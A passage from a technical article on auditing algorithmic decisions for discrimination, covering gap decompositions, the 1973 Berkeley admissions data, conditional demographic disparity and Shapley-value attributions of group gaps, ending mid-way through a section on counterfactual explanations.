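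The reference rate matters even more when a model learns from past decisions. A model trained on these 2,000 decisions without data on sex could learn the pooled rates, 17% and 43%. It would treat men and women alike within each programme, so an auditor comparing its decisions programme by programme would find no unexplained gap. But its overall gap would still be 15.6 points, 3.6 more than the average rates can explain, because the old bias against women would persist as a bias against applicants to medicine.

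Žliobaitė and colleagues found this effect in simulations with 10,000 men and 10,000 women. In one simulation, the programme did not affect admission, but decision trees that never received the applicants' sex used the programme as a stand-in for it. The researchers therefore required a model to accept men and women at equal rates within each programme, and required those rates to match the corrected ones.

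### Berkeley, 1973

The invented university has a real counterpart in the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, it had 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants for graduate study, and it admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. According to Wachter and colleagues, the statistician Peter Bickel and two co-authors looked for the departments responsible and found that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After accounting for department, they found a small bias in favour of women.

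DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reproduces textbook figures for six of the departments, whose names Berkeley withheld. The table below uses these figures, except for the number of men in department A, which comes from Wachter and colleagues.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
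| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Across the six departments, the admission rate is about 14 points higher for men than for women. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, compared with 7% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* removes the effect of department by weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The weighted average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women.

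At Berkeley the gap between the sexes varies by department, so the choice of reference rate matters a good deal. Here are the two cases, in percentage points. A minus sign means the unexplained part favours women.

| Reference rate | Invented university, explained | Invented university, unexplained | Berkeley, explained | Berkeley, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 12 | 10 | 14.3 | −0.1 |
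| Women's | 12 | 10 | 21.3 | −7.1 |
| Average of the two | 12 | 10 | 17.8 | −3.6 |
| Pooled | 15.6 | 6.4 | 15.6 | −1.4 |

The Berkeley figures do not show bias against women within departments, whichever reference rate is used. Depending on the rate, the bias in their favour ranges from almost nothing to 7 percentage points, and most of it comes from department A, where only 108 women applied.

Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that there was no discrimination at Berkeley. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that decisions within departments did not, on the whole, disadvantage women. They don't show why women applied where they did, or why the departments women preferred had so few places per applicant.

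### The older method from labour economics

Social scientists split gaps this way long before computer scientists did. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to different rates within each category. Her version with averaged rates is the same formula that Žliobaitė and colleagues use. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied the idea to wages, and the method is now called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

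Oaxaca and Blinder replaced the categories with a regression for each group. Suppose men at a firm earn 10 dollars an hour plus 1 dollar for each year of experience, and women earn 10 dollars plus 80 cents per year. The men average 12 years and the women 8, so average pay is 22 dollars for men and 16.40 for women. The men's four extra years explain 4 dollars of the 5.60 gap if valued at the men's rate, leaving 1.60 unexplained. At the women's rate, they explain 3.20 and leave 2.40. Economists have long disagreed about which rate to use, and the same disagreement continues in the fairness literature.

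The regression can handle many factors at once, including continuous ones such as years of experience, without sorting people into categories. But the auditor has to assume how each factor relates to the outcome. If a year of experience is worth more early in a career than late, a regression that fits a straight line will count some of the gap as explained when it isn't, or the reverse.

### Conditional demographic disparity

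Wachter and colleagues wanted a statistic that European courts could use, and proposed conditional demographic disparity. It compares the make-up of the people who succeeded with the make-up of those who did not, among applicants who share some attributes R:

A_R = protected group's share of the successful applicants with attributes R

D_R = protected group's share of the unsuccessful applicants with attributes R

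There is a disparity wherever D_R is larger than A_R. The two are equal exactly when the protected group and everyone else have the same acceptance rate among people with attributes R. For the invented university, with R as the choice of programme:

| | Women among the accepted | Women among the rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 190 of 600 (31.7%) | 810 of 1,400 (57.9%) | 26.2 points |
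| Medicine | 120 of 170 (70.6%) | 680 of 830 (81.9%) | 11.3 points |
| Computer science | 70 of 430 (16.3%) | 130 of 570 (22.8%) | 6.5 points |
| Average of the programmes | 43.4% | 52.4% | 8.9 points |

The last row weights each programme by its number of applicants, which is the same for every programme here. Wachter and colleagues calculate that, after conditioning on department, women make up 42% of those admitted to Berkeley and 40% of those rejected.

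The 8.9 points are on a different scale from the 10 unexplained points. They compare women's share of rejected applications with their share of accepted ones, which depends on how many women applied and how selective the programme is. Women's acceptance rate is 10 points lower than men's in both programmes, but the disparity is 11.3 points in one and 6.5 in the other. The average can also hide one programme that favours women and another that favours men, so an auditor should always publish each programme's figures alongside it.

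Wachter and colleagues compare their measure with a cruder test they find implicit in European judgments, which checks whether the protected group makes up a majority of those who lose out. In their example, a company with 100 white employees and 10 Black ones disadvantages all 10 Black employees. It could escape this test by also disadvantaging 10 white employees. Their measure avoids the problem by comparing the group's share of those who lose out with its share of those who don't, so it works better for small minorities.

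They leave judges to decide which factors to condition on and how large a disparity is too large, rather than offering the measure as a test that a company passes or fails. They also warn against searching every combination of attributes for a disparity, since some combinations will show one by chance.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, doubt that any single measure can capture the law. They point out that when users of a measure can specify which characteristics justify a gap, its normative assumptions become less explicit. They also observe that the European Court of Justice rarely relies on statistics, so auditors can draw few general rules from its judgments about which justifications it will accept.

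Legal reasoning can differ greatly from a comparison of rates, as in *YS v NK*, one of the cases Wachter and colleagues discuss. The claimant argued that cuts to a kind of large pension put older men at a disadvantage. The Advocate General, who advises the court, was unpersuaded because any greater effect on men would reflect an existing inequality in men's favour. Conditional demographic disparity doesn't account for which group was already better off. Wachter and colleagues could fairly reply that they deliberately left such matters to the judge. But in that case the measure is a tidy way to present evidence, and calling it a "gold standard", as they do, overstates its role.

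It also matters when an auditor conditions on legitimate factors. Under European law, as Weerts and colleagues explain, a claimant who produces enough evidence of discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. If an auditor conditions on the defendant's preferred factors from the start, the audit may never find a disadvantage, and the defendant then never has to justify those factors. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework requires a comparison equivalent to demographic parity, with no conditioning, when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation. This avoids the problem, and auditors elsewhere would do well to report the unconditional gap first.

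### Exempt features

Some laws excuse gaps that arise from particular factors. The US Equal Pay Act, for example, exempts pay differences explained by merit or seniority. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on such exemptions. It divides a model's inputs into critical features, whose effects are exempt, and general features, which the model may use only to the extent that they do not discriminate. A fire department may need recruits who can lift a certain weight, even if the requirement favours men. An employer might treat test scores as critical and reference letters as general.

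The measure tested in practice is conditional mutual information, which is how much a decision reveals about someone's protected attribute when the critical features are already known. It is zero when the groups have equal acceptance rates at every value of those features. For the invented university, with the programme as the critical feature, it is 0.006 bits, compared with 0.042 bits without conditioning, and figures like these would be hard to explain to a judge.

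Conditioning on a factor such as income can excuse discrimination, but it is more useful for uncovering discrimination that does not show up in the overall rates. Dutta and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for expensive housing that is shown to white people with incomes above some threshold and to Black people with incomes below it. If half of each group is above the threshold, both groups see the advertisement equally often, and demographic parity holds. But the Black people who could afford the housing never see it. Conditioning on income exposes this, because anyone who knows a person's income and whether they saw the advertisement can work out their race.

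Dutta and colleagues set four requirements for a measure of non-exempt discrimination:

- It should be zero if every feature is exempt.
- It should be above zero if the decision carries information about the protected attribute that the exempt features lack.
- It should be able to detect discrimination that the overall rates mask.
- It should be zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision.

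They prove that no measure calculated only from observed data can meet all four. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) likewise argues that such criteria cannot conclusively settle questions of fairness.

Conditioning can break the requirement about causal influence. In a hypothetical case, an employer hires everyone who passes a skills test, regardless of sex. Half of men and half of women can pass, so it hires half of each. Among people who can pass, a college admitted 80% of the men and 60% of the women. Among those who can't, it admitted 40% of the men and 20% of the women. As a result, 67% of male graduates and 75% of female graduates pass the test, compared with 25% of male non-graduates and 33% of female non-graduates. An auditor who treats a degree as explanatory will find that the employer favours women by 8 points at each level of education, but this gap arises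 because the college demanded more of women.

Dutta and colleagues have a measure that meets all four requirements, but it needs a causal model of how the protected attribute affects the inputs.

### When discrimination has shaped the explanatory attribute

The main objection to all of these methods is that, if discrimination shaped the explanatory attribute, conditioning on it hides some of the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

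Weerts and colleagues mention employers who set new recruits' pay based on their past salaries. Suppose an employer gives every recruit 5% more than their last job paid. Men and women with the same past salary receive the same new salary, so past salary explains the whole gap. But the employer has still passed on any discrimination by earlier employers.

A decomposition might miss outside influences on which programme people apply to. Suppose the invented university treats the sexes equally, accepting 20% of applicants to medicine and 40% to computer science. The choice of programme then explains all of the 12-point gap between men's and women's acceptance rates. Now suppose that the university's own advisers had talked 300 women out of computer science and into medicine. Without that advice, 500 women would have applied to each programme and the university would have accepted 30% of women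 instead of 24%, so the advice accounts for half of the gap. The table would be the same if those women had chosen medicine on their own, so nobody could detect the advisers' influence from the table alone.

Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the bad discrimination in the historical data comes only from direct use of the protected attribute. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, class conditional demographic disparity as "bias transforming", meaning that it does not accept existing social bias as a neutral starting point. That can only be true of the factors left out of R, because the measure takes any bias in R as given.

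The objection goes too far if it rules out all conditioning. History has shaped almost every qualification an employer or lender might consider, so an auditor who refused to condition on any of them would be left with demographic parity and would blame Berkeley's admissions staff for a gap that their decisions did not produce. Asking who shaped an attribute helps the auditor decide whether to condition on it. A university should not be able to explain a gap by citing applicants' choices if its own advisers steered them, but it has a better case if the cause is that girls' schools in the region never taught computing. Whether the law accepts that case is a question of justification. Where the answer is in doubt, the auditor can report the result both ways. In the original admissions example, the unexplained gap is 10 points if the choice of programme is a legitimate factor and 22 if it is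 not.

### Who nominates the attributes

The standard reply to the objection is that the law or experts in the field, not analysts, should choose the explanatory attributes. Žliobaitė and colleagues take this position, as do Kamiran and Žliobaitė in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013). *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) explains that the choice of variables needs an outside justification because the mathematics of conditioning cannot provide one.

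An income dataset shows why analysts need this restraint. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried its attributes one at a time as explanations for the gap between men's and women's incomes. Race explained none of the gap, and working hours explained some. The "relationship" attribute explained a great deal, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it is close to a record of sex. A program that searched for the attribute with the most explanatory power could easily pick it.

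Outside nomination of an explanatory factor lets others see and contest the choice, but it does not guarantee that someone competent will make it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues applied conditional demographic disparity to three well-known datasets, using education to explain income, previous convictions to explain reoffending, and grades to explain law school admissions. They say these choices were arbitrary because they had no access to suitable experts. Previous convictions are a contentious choice, since they depend partly on whom the police watch.

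Even a clear legal exemption doesn't fully determine how much of a gap is legitimate. A statute may exempt merit, but the auditor's data will contain supervisors' ratings, which a biased supervisor can use to disguise discrimination as merit. An attribute is also either nominated as legitimate or not, though discrimination may have shaped only part of it. To separate that part from the rest, the auditor needs a causal account of how the groups came to differ.

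Choosing a legitimate attribute also doesn't settle how finely to divide it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues sorted law school applicants into three grade bands, with everyone from 2.5 to 3.4 in the middle one. If one group clusters near the top of that band and another near the bottom, some of the gap between them within the band reflects grades. Finer bands would fix this but leave fewer people in each.

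The same problem grows with every attribute the experts add. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that once each applicant has a unique combination of attributes, there is nobody to compare them with and the measured discrimination disappears. They suggest grouping similar people by computer instead, after leaving out attributes that track sex too closely. An employer facing an audit has an incentive to propose more attributes, so the auditor should also report how many applicants of each sex still have a comparable applicant of the other sex.

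## Tracing a group gap to the model's inputs

Once an auditor knows how much of a gap legitimate factors explain, she still has to find out which of the model's inputs produce the gap to decide what to check next. If most of it comes from late payments, for example, she will want to know whether the lender records late payments equally well for both groups.

The easiest model to take apart is one that adds up points. Take a lender that scores applicants with this formula:

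score = 3 × income + 2 × job tenure − 4 × late payments

Each input is in standardised units, where 0 is the national average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Applicants from group A score 1.3 on average and those from group B score −0.5, a gap of 1.8. Each input's part of the gap is its weight times the difference between the two groups' averages for that input.

| | Average in A | Average in B | Difference | Weight | Part of the gap |
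|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Job tenure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Late payments | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | | 1.8 |

Late payments have the largest weight, but income accounts for two-thirds of the gap because the groups differ four times as much in income as in late payments. An auditor who looked only at the weights would have wrongly concluded that late payments contribute most to the gap.

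### A gap in scores and a gap in approvals

The table divides a gap in scores, but applicants care about approvals, which also depend on the lender's cut-off. Suppose that within each group the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0, it approves 59.5% of group A and 46.3% of group B, a gap of 13.2 points. If it approves only scores above 10, the rates are 5.3% and 2.6%, and the gap shrinks to 2.7 points, although the ratio of group B's rate to group A's worsens from 0.78 to 0.48. The gap in average scores is 1.8 in both cases.

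The inputs' shares of the gap can also change when we measure approvals instead of scores. Say the whole difference in average income comes from a tenth of group A, who have 4 units more income than similar people in group B. Income still adds 1.2 to the score gap. But if these people would get loans even without the extra income, the gap in approvals comes entirely from job tenure and late payments.

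A gap in approval rates needs a separate calculation from a gap in average scores. Multiplying each input's weight by the difference between the groups' averages doesn't work for approvals, because an extra point changes the decision only for an applicant who is just short of the cut-off.

### The Shapley value, step by step

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when the amount each member adds depends on who has already joined. To explain a model, analysts treat its inputs as the team members.

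For example, a stricter lender might approve only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record. Half of its applicants are in group A and half are in group B. In group A, 80% have a steady job and 90% have a clean record, compared with 60% and 50% in group B. Within each group, having a steady job is independent of having a clean record, so the lender approves 72% of group A, 30% of group B and 51% of applicants overall.

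One applicant has a steady job but once paid late, and the lender refuses him. The explanation has to account for the drop from the average approval rate of 51% to his 0%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with none of his inputs known, which gives 51%.
2. Reveal his inputs one at a time, filling in the unknown ones from randomly chosen applicants. Once his steady job is known, the figure is 70%, the share of all applicants with a clean record. Once his late payment is known as well, it is 0%.
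3. Repeat this for every other order of revealing the inputs.
4. Average each input's changes over all the orders.

| Order | Change from the steady job | Change from the late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | +19 points | −70 points |
| Payment record first | 0 | −51 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +9.5 points | −60.5 points |

The two values add up to −51 points, as they should. The steady job gets some credit even though it could not help him once the lender had seen the late payment.

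For any number of inputs n, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the result when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. A model with 12 inputs has 4,096 possible sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets.

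For a weighted sum like the first lender's score, the order doesn't matter. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that an input's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Averaging these Shapley values within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the same 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4 as the table.

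### From one prediction to a gap

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, keep Shapley's formula and change what it divides. Write f for the model's output. For each applicant, define

g = f ÷ (group A's share of applicants), if the applicant is in group A

g = −f ÷ (group B's share of applicants), if the applicant is in group B

Then v(S) is the average of g over all applicants when each keeps their own values for the inputs in S and takes the other values from a randomly chosen applicant. Dividing by a group's share turns an average over everyone into an average over that group, and the minus sign subtracts group B from group A. So v(S) is the gap that the inputs in S would produce if the groups did not differ in the others. With no inputs in S it is zero, and with all of them it is the real gap. This leads to the sum rule:

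sum of the inputs' contributions = average output for group A − average output for group B

For the stricter lender, f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The groups differ by 20 points in steady jobs, and a random applicant has a 70% chance of a clean record, so jobs alone would produce a gap of 14 points. Payment records alone would produce a gap of 28 points. The two together produce the full 42-point gap, so jobs contribute 14 points and payment records 28.

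When f is a decision, the contributions add up to the demographic parity gap in approvals. Begley and colleagues mostly use predicted probabilities, so the contributions add up to the gap in average predictions. The two gaps are the same only if the model approves people at random, with each person's predicted probability as their chance of approval.

The method also works for other fairness measures. Averaging only over people who would repay shows how much each input contributes to the gap in true positive rates, one of the two rates that equalised odds compares. Averaging within each level of an accepted explanatory attribute, such as the choice of degree programme, shows how much each input contributes to the part of the group gap that the attribute doesn't explain.

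The sum rule makes it hard to hide a gap with this kind of explanation. A model can stop using sex and keep nearly all of its gap by relying on proxies, but its inputs' contributions must still add up to the gap that remains.

### What the census data show

Begley and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset, which contains American census records. They trained a small neural network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then calculated two Shapley values for each input, one for its contribution to accuracy and one for its contribution to the gap between men and women. Marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap.

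Comparing how much each input widens the gap with how much it improves accuracy helps an auditor decide which inputs to question. An input that widens the gap and adds little accuracy is hard to defend. Marital status is a more difficult case, because removing it would make the model less accurate. The comparison cannot establish whether marital status is a proper ground for the decision, and an input can improve accuracy because it acts as a proxy for sex.

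The researchers then trained a correction that nearly closed the gap, and divided the corrected model's gap among its inputs as well. Marital status and other inputs still pushed men's and women's predictions apart, but sex and its near-duplicate, "relationship", pushed them back together by almost the same amount. Someone who saw only the total would have thought that the model no longer distinguished between men and women.

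*Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers* (Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues, 2024) divides the gap in decisions among the model's inputs at each cut-off. On the COMPAS data, with race left out of the inputs, age group contributed most to the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, and it widened the gap at every cut-off. Among defendants under 25, 66% counted as reoffenders and 70% were Black, compared with 24% and 42% among those over 45. A model that rates young people as risky will therefore give a high rating to a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants.

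Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.35 roughly halved the gap, and moving it to 0.8 almost eliminated it. The result at 0.8 is less of an improvement than it seems, because a model that rates hardly anyone as high-risk has few false positives in either group, so the gap in percentage points has to be small.

They also applied the method to predictions of which law students would pass the bar exam. Admission test scores contributed most to the gap between white and non-white students. The gap between men and women was close to zero, as was each input's contribution to it. An auditor therefore can't assume that an input that contributes to the gap for one protected attribute also does so for another.

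Pelegrina and colleagues retrain the model on every possible set of inputs, which means 127 versions for the seven inputs in COMPAS. Begley and colleagues keep the trained model and change only the data they feed it. The difference matters in an audit because a model retrained without one input will rely more heavily on the others. An auditor usually wants to know how the lender's own model uses its inputs, whereas retraining shows how a model could use them.

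### Errors planted in a simulated lender

The cause of a gap is rarely known in real data, so it is hard to check whether an attribution is right. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the SHAP software's documentation, avoids this problem by simulating loan applicants. Four hidden factors, such as income and spending restraint, determine who defaults. The model's only inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error, and the simulation adds errors one by one.

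| Error in the simulated data | Effect on women's predicted risk | Inputs that carry the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Women's incomes understated by up to 30,000 dollars | Higher | Reported income |
| Some of women's late payments missing | Lower | Late payments |
| Some of women's defaults missing | None | None |
| The same, plus an input that tracks sex | Lower | The added input |
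| The same, plus women's job histories understated | None measurable | The added input and job history, in opposite directions |

The missing defaults are an error in the labels, the past outcomes from which the model learns. They produce no gap at first because none of the four inputs indicates who is a woman. When the simulation adds a "brand X purchase score", an invented shopping measure correlated with sex, the model uses it to reproduce the error. The attribution assigns the resulting gap to the purchase score, although the lender measures that score accurately.

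An auditor should break down the gap by input even when it is zero, because the two errors in the last row of the table cancel out on average but not for each woman. Women who do not shop at brand X get no benefit from the purchase score and are still harmed by the understated job histories.

The documentation suggests adding sex to the model, only as a diagnostic, to find out whether an input's contribution to the gap comes from bad labels or from bad measurement of that input. In the simulation, this moved the purchase score's entire contribution to sex but left job history's unchanged. The purchase score's contribution therefore came only from errors in the labels, while job history had a measurement error of its own.

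This is a clever test, but the simulation is an easy case. Its model adds up a separate effect for each input, and men and women differ only in the planted errors. With real data, the sex input would also pick up any true difference in default rates that the other inputs miss. A large contribution from sex would then show that recorded outcomes differ between similar men and women, but not that the records are wrong.

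A more basic limit, according to the documentation, is that if women in the data report lower incomes, the attribution points to reported income whether they really earn less or the records understate their pay. The remedies differ because a lender can correct errors in the records, which narrows the gap and makes the model more accurate. To find out which is the case, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as payslips or tax records for a sample of applicants.

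### Testing whether a contribution is real

Contributions estimated from a sample are subject to chance, just as the overall gap is. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues test each one separately, using a method with two stages. The first stage treats the groups as the team and divides the model's overall result between men and women. The difference between the two shares reproduces the ordinary gap, up to a scaling factor. The second stage divides each group's share among the inputs. For input k, the test statistic is

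z = (contribution to men's share − contribution to women's share) ÷ standard error of the difference

They applied it to the same census data, with only four inputs and a combination of five kinds of model. The measure was the true positive rate, here the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified. They report results relative to a random classifier's rate of 50%. Converted to percentage points, the rate was about 24 points higher for men, and the inputs contributed as follows:

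| Input | Contribution to men's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.5 | 18.3 to 24.7 |
| Weekly hours | 14.1 | 10.9 to 17.2 |
| Years of education | 3.4 | −1.8 to 8.5 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −22.0 to −7.6 |

The education figure could easily be noise, while the other three are clearly different from zero. The marital status figure is negative, so that input narrowed the gap. Yet Pelegrina and colleagues, using the same dataset, found that marital status and "relationship" widened it the most. They measured the gap by equalised odds, which includes false positives, and gave their model ten inputs, including "relationship", which overlaps with marital status. The sign of an input's contribution can evidently depend on choices like these, even when its confidence interval is narrow.

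The result also depends on the rule for dividing the total. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four alternatives from game theory. Under the Equal Surplus value, age contributes 41 points instead of 21.5. Under the Solidarity value, education becomes significant and marital status does not. They settle these disagreements by majority, counting an input as a source of unfairness if it is significant under at least three of the five rules. This is better than picking one rule after seeing the results, but all five results come from the same data and models, so they are weaker evidence than five separate studies would be.

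A regulator considering a remedy should ask for each group's share separately, because an input can contribute the same amount to the gap in different ways. If the input raises both groups' approval rates but raises men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If it raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence helps women.

The tests are also fairly quick, taking about 8 minutes for four inputs and all five rules on a 56-core machine. Repeated resampling took well over an hour for each rule. But the number of input sets doubles with each added input, and commercial credit models can have hundreds of inputs.

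### Where in the range of an input the gap lies

An input can contribute nothing to a gap between groups even when the gap occurs only among people with certain values of that input. For example, a lender might approve every applicant with a high income, and approve low earners only if they have a clean payment record. Half of each group has a low income. At every income level, 40% of group A and 20% of group B have clean records. The lender therefore approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B. The Shapley value assigns all 10 points of the gap to payment records and none to income, since the groups have the same income distribution. But the gap occurs only among low earners, where it is 20 points.

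Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a way to find such places. The auditor sends the lender one applicant from each group, and the lender returns only the difference between the two decisions: 1 if it would approve just the applicant from group A, −1 if just the one from group B, and 0 if it would treat them alike. Averaged over random pairs, the answers give the demographic parity gap. A bias probe for income sorts the pairs by the two applicants' incomes and averages within each combination:

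| | B applicant has low income | B applicant has high income |
|---|---|---|
| A applicant has low income | +20 points | −60 points |
| A applicant has high income | +80 points | 0 |

The four figures average 10 points, which is the overall gap. An auditor looking for unequal treatment should start with +20 and 0, which compare people with similar incomes. The other two are large mainly because the lender prefers high earners, whatever their group. Ajarra and Basu rank inputs by how large these differences get, ignoring their sign, so pairs with very different incomes can dominate the ranking.

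On the COMPAS data, the probes showed larger disparities for non-white defendants with several earlier arrests. On a dataset of school students, the model's gap between girls and boys was larger among those who had failed classes. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading a probe as a measure of an input's importance or as a causal effect. In the lending example, the gap occurs at low incomes, but payment records produce it.

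The lender never directly reveals its decision on any one applicant, so its model is harder to copy. That could make companies more willing to accept an audit.

### The choice of baseline data

Every Shapley value compares the model's output with a baseline, the data that fill in for unknown inputs. So far the baseline has been a random draw from all applicants. Some software uses a single reference applicant instead, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely contain a neutral one, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution. The stricter lender, with its gap of 42 points, shows how much:

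| Baseline | Contribution of steady jobs | Contribution of payment records |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 14 points | 28 points |
| Someone with no steady job and no clean record | 21 points | 21 points |
| Approved applicants only | 11 points | 31 points |

All three rows add up to the true gap, so checking the sum rule would not reveal the change. When the reference applicant has neither qualification, neither input can create a gap without the other, so each gets half of it. Approved applicants have both qualifications, so when they are the reference, each input can create a gap alone, and payment records get a larger share because they differ more between the groups.

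Each of these answers is calculated correctly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the baseline data changes the quantity the software estimates. The actual applicants are usually the best baseline for an audit, because the gap arose among them. A lender that prefers another baseline should have to explain why, since it could pick the one that gives the least weight to an embarrassing input.

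The first lender's points formula doesn't have this problem. Changing the baseline shifts every applicant's income contribution by the same amount, and that amount cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's.

### Correlated inputs

The interventional approach, as Chen and colleagues call it, fills in unknown inputs at random. This treats the inputs as unrelated, which they seldom are. The approach they call observational fills in the unknown inputs from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

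Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income. An applicant's income is 1 unit above average, and so is the wealth of her district, which the lender does not use. The two have a correlation of 0.8. The interventional approach gives income all 3 points and the district none. Under the observational approach, the district's wealth alone predicts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, but it adds nothing once her income is known. Averaging over the two orders in which the variables can be considered gives the district (2.4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.2 points and leaves 1.8 for income. If group A were 1 unit ahead of group B in both income and district wealth, each approach would split the 3-point gap between the groups as it splits this applicant's 3 points.

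There is disagreement about whether an input the model doesn't use should get any credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this question to redlining, the practice of refusing loans by district as a way of refusing them by race. A critic of redlining may want race to get credit even though the lender never records it.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from LendingClub, an online lender, and then set each applicant's inputs to the average, starting with the most important. Predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs by interventional values. The observational values gave credit to inputs that the model barely used, so changing those inputs did little to lower the predicted risk.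 In a search for the genes that determine the response to a cancer drug, where the researchers cared about the biology and not the model, they found more of the right genes with the observational values.

An auditor has a use for both. The interventional version shows which inputs the lender's model uses. For the observational version, she can add sex to the list of inputs even though the model does not receive it. If sex then gets credit, the model's inputs carry information about sex that affects its predictions. (Chen and colleagues concede that checking for correlations directly would also find such proxies.)

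As in the postcode lender example, a model can give the protected attribute no importance and still have a gap between groups. Ferrara proves that this cannot happen in a linear model with independent inputs, but real inputs are rarely independent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that when inputs are correlated, SHAP can divide importance between race and postcode in a way that is technically correct but misleading about the source of the discrimination.

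The interventional approach runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model's output for these may be arbitrary because its training data contained no such cases. The observational approach avoids this problem, but the auditor has to estimate how all the inputs relate to one another, and errors in that estimate carry over into the attribution.

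Correlation between inputs can create a gap even when the groups have identical averages. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 3 × income + 2 × job tenure, and both inputs follow the same bell curve in both groups. The correlation between income and tenure is 0.8 in group A and zero in group B. The average score is the same, but group A's scores are more spread out because its high earners tend to have long tenure. With a cut-off of 5, the lender approves about 15% of group A and 8% of group B. Neither input would produce a gap alone, so the Shapley value assigns half of the gap to each. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) calls such an effect "covariance disparity" and treats it as separate from the inputs' own contributions. This seems more informative than splitting the effect between the inputs, because correcting either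 input's average would not remove it.

Inputs can also be correlated because one affects another. If members of group B earn less because employers dismiss them sooner, some of the 1.2 points that the first lender's table assigns to income are an effect of short job tenure. Fragkathoulas and colleagues point out that dividing a gap among inputs ignores such causal relationships, and describe an alternative that divides it among the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision.

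## Reading explanations of single decisions for signs of discrimination

An auditor can compare thousands of applicants, but a person who complains about a refusal usually has only the explanation of his own case. Suppose the lender that approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B decides with the points formula:

score = 3 × income + 2 × job tenure − 4 × late payments

The lender approves applicants who score 1 or more and does not record anyone's group. One applicant from group B has an average income (0), slightly longer tenure than average (0.2) and slightly more late payments than average (0.1). His score is 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the lender refuses him.

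The lender could tell him that with an income a third of a unit higher, he would have scored 1 and got the loan. That is a correct counterfactual explanation. As with the postcode lender, changing his group would not affect the result.

Neither fact is relevant to the 18-point gap. His explanation depends only on his own inputs, the formula and the cut-off, while the gap also depends on how income, tenure and late payments are distributed in the two groups. If everyone else in group B got a pay rise large enough to close the gap, his explanation would stay the same.

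### How a search finds a counterfactual

For a complicated model, a computer has to search for the change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered applicant x′ who makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + distance(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant and f is the model's score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The program repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, which can produce different explanations of the same refusal.

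The choice of distance affects which explanation comes out. Any one of these changes would get our applicant his loan:

| Input | Change needed on its own |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.33 |
| Job tenure | +0.50 |
| Late payments | −0.25 |

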